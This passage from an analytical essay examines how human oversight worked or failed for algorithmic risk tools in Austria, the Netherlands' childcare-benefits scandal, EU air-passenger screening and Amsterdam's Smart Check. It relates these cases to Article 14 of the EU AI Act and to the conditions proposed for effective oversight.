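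The legal dispute also barely addressed the tool's purpose. The AMS intended to spend most on people with medium prospects. Those with low prospects would have kept access to 90–95% of support measures but lost the expensive specialist training. An adviser could move someone who had been put in the wrong group, but people correctly placed in the lowest group would still have lost that training.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits model

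The Dutch tax administration pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and later checks whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to give claims a risk score, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

Amnesty International's 2021 report on the model, *Xenophobic Machines*, stresses that the official who received a selected claim knew it was high-risk but not why. If a claim had scored highly because of the applicant's nationality, the official couldn't see that and discount it. She could only search the file for problems, and childcare files often contain some, such as a missing signature or a payment that doesn't match the contract.

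Under Dutch law as the administration and courts applied it until October 2019, parents who could not account for part of their childcare costs could lose the whole allowance and have to repay it, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. An official's check was the step that turned a risk score into a debt, and even a careful check could ruin a family if it found a real but trivial fault.

The checks could also make the model look better than it was. Suppose one claim in ten contains a minor fault, whatever the applicant's nationality, and the model sends officials 1,000 claims from foreign nationals and none from Dutch citizens. The officials will find about 100 faults in the foreign nationals' claims and none in the Dutch citizens' claims, which they never checked. Anyone who treats these results as a test of the model will conclude that it picks the right people, and a model trained on them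 will keep selecting foreign nationals. Checking a random sample of the other claims would show that faults are just as common among Dutch citizens.

A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers and the tax administration, but also parliament, which had passed the strict law, and the administrative courts, which had upheld its harsh application. The government resigned the following month. The Dutch data protection authority found the tax administration's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 fined it €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data.

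The model was only part of the scandal. In other cases, fraud investigators, rather than the model, chose to target all the customers of particular childminding agencies. Removing the model would have spared some families, but the repayment rule would still have harmed the others.

### Air passengers and the human check the EU court required

Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send booking data, including names, itineraries, payment details and baggage information, to a passenger information unit in each member state. Software compares the data with police databases and preset criteria to identify people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. An official must review any match before the unit passes it to the police or another authority.

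A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the Belgian law that put the directive into effect. In its judgment of 21 June 2022 (case C-817/19), the CJEU noted that individual review in 2018 and 2019 showed that at least five out of six people the software identified were wrong matches.

These reviewers rejected at least 83% of the results, so they were clearly not approving by default. Polish clerks, by comparison, refused under 1%. The reviewers are not necessarily better overseers, since many false matches may be easy to spot, for example when two travellers share a name. The 83% figure also comes from the reviewers' own decisions, so it does not measure how many of their rejections were mistaken.

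With so many wrong matches, almost any review improves accuracy. By the break-even rule for overrides, a reviewer only has to be more than a fifth as likely to reject a wrong match as a correct one. But the two errors have very different consequences. Rejecting a correct match could let a dangerous person travel, so a nervous reviewer has a reason to forward doubtful matches, even though this can harm innocent passengers.

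The Court held that the suitability of the whole system "essentially depends" on this human check working properly. It upheld the directive only on a strict reading, which included detailed demands on the check:

| Question | What the Court required for air passengers | What the AI Act provides |
|---|---|---|
| Which results must a person review? | Every match, individually and by non-automated means | No general rule; two people for certain biometric matches |
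| By what standard? | Clear, precise and objective criteria, applied uniformly within the unit | Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly |
| What if the reviewer finds no reasonable suspicion? | The unit must not pass the match on | She must be able to disregard the output |
| What if person and machine disagree? | Authorities must give preference to the individual review | She must be able to override the output |
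| Must she look for discrimination? | Yes, and hold back results she has reason to think discriminatory | Oversight must aim to reduce risks to fundamental rights |
| What must the office record? | Documentation of the processing, including the human review | The system's automatic logs |

Article 14 gives overseers powers, while the Court also specified when to use them. If Polish clerks had been required to apply written criteria, they could have cited them to justify a changed profile to their supervisors. Uniform criteria would also have eased the ministry's worry that overrides made offices inconsistent. The drawback is that an official following a checklist may miss an unusual fact that a good judge or hotline worker would notice. That risk is probably acceptable when deciding whether a booking record supports a reasonable suspicion, but it would be more serious for an adviser judging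 somebody's motivation to work.

The Court also held that the directive's requirement for "pre-determined" criteria rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. Such a system might make it impossible to know why the software had matched a passenger, which could make the individual review redundant. The Dutch official was in much the same position. Article 14 does not rule out such systems, and it leaves providers of opaque systems to work out how people can interpret the output. Oddly, Article 14 might not apply to some of the passenger systems for which the Court described oversight in such detail, because software restricted to rules written entirely by people may not count as AI under the Act.

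Passengers must also be able to challenge a decision. The authorities don't have to reveal the criteria during the administrative procedure, but they must let passengers understand how the criteria and the software work, so that they can decide whether to go to court. If they do, the judges must be able to examine the criteria. The Court added that the units, their data protection officers and the national supervisory authorities need enough staff and equipment for their reviews.

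The campaign network EDRi argues in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* that the five-in-six figure should itself have been enough to show that the automated analysis is unsuitable. The Court had reasoned that false matches limit the system's usefulness but do not remove it, since the software had already identified passengers who posed a risk. This shows that the system sometimes works, which is a low standard for justifying the collection of everyone's booking data. The review also intrudes on privacy, because officials have to examine the records of the 500 wrongly matched passengers closely to clear them. Even a better reviewer would have to do this.

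The judgment is evidence of what the law requires, and the units may not do all of it. Still, a national court could check whether they meet most of these demands. It could ask for the written criteria and the records of past reviews, whereas it would have much less to ask for when applying the word "effectively" in Article 14.

### Four conditions, four systems

A human had the final say in all four cases, so Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight distinguish the cases more clearly than that test does.

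| | Poland | Austria (as designed) | Netherlands | Air passengers (as the Court requires) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Causal power** | On paper, but clerks feared using it | Strong; the software could not undo a correction | The official could clear a claim, but not soften the repayment rule | Strong; a rejected match goes no further |
| **Epistemic access** | Partial: she met the person but had little time | Good: an interview, an explanation and a list of what the score left out | Poor: no reason for the selection | Good, if the criteria are clear |
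| **Self-control** | Weak, because of the workload | Unknown | Uncertain | Depends on staffing |
| **Fitting intentions** | Undermined by fear of supervisors | Supported by checks for routine acceptance | Undermined by the pressure to find fraud | Reviewers must look for discrimination, but may fear missing a terrorist |

The Dutch case shows a limit of this framework. An official there could have met all four conditions when judging whether a claim contained a fault, and the result could still have been a disaster. The conditions concern reducing a risk, so they help little if the office defines that risk as fraud by parents and ignores the damage its own demands do to them.

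### What Article 14 could have changed, and what it could not

If applied well, Article 14 and the duties on deployers in Article 26 might have prevented several of these failures. The Dutch official should have received an explanation of the score, because an overseer who sees only "high risk" cannot interpret the output correctly. If she had seen that nationality raised the score, she or a colleague might have objected years earlier. The Polish job centres would have had to give clerks real authority and support, which is hard to do while punishing them for using that authority. A planted-error test like the one in Spain's guide would probably have exposed the Polish problem within weeks, since clerks who reject one result in 100 cannot be catching many errors.

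All this assumes the Act would have covered these systems. A fixed table of points like Poland's may not count as AI. The head of the AMS contrasts AI with the "regression calculations" in his agency's tool, but a regression that learns its weights from data might still meet the Act's definition of AI.

Other failures lay in the policies themselves. Better human oversight would not have given Polish job centres more to offer people in profile III, restored specialist training to Austrians with poor prospects, or made the Dutch repayment rule proportionate. Green would examine the policy first, because his institutional oversight requires an agency to justify a tool and win public approval before staff use it. Poland's Constitutional Court made a related objection when it ruled that parliament should have decided which data the tool used.

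But the Dutch case also counts against relying on public approval. Parliament had passed the childcare law, at a time when politicians were demanding a tougher line on benefit fraud. The risk model might well have won a vote in 2013. Evidence about who would be told to repay money, and how much, would have been more useful than the vote.

Amsterdam later came close to the procedure Green describes. In June 2025, MIT Technology Review, the investigative group Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* published an account of Smart Check, a model the city had built to select welfare applications for its staff to investigate further. The city left nationality out of the model, tested for bias and consulted a council that represents welfare recipients, which opposed the plan. When an early version wrongly flagged people with a migrant background too often, the developers reweighted the training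 data. The city then tried the model on real applications in 2023. The wrong flags now fell disproportionately on Dutch nationals and women, the model brought no clear improvement over the existing process, and the city abandoned it.

Investigators reading one file at a time would probably have missed this pattern. The city found it by comparing groups, and had decided beforehand that a bad result could end the project. Few providers would want that condition in a contract. Dropping the model also does not show that Amsterdam's caseworkers choose fairly whom to investigate. Finding that out would require the same kind of test.
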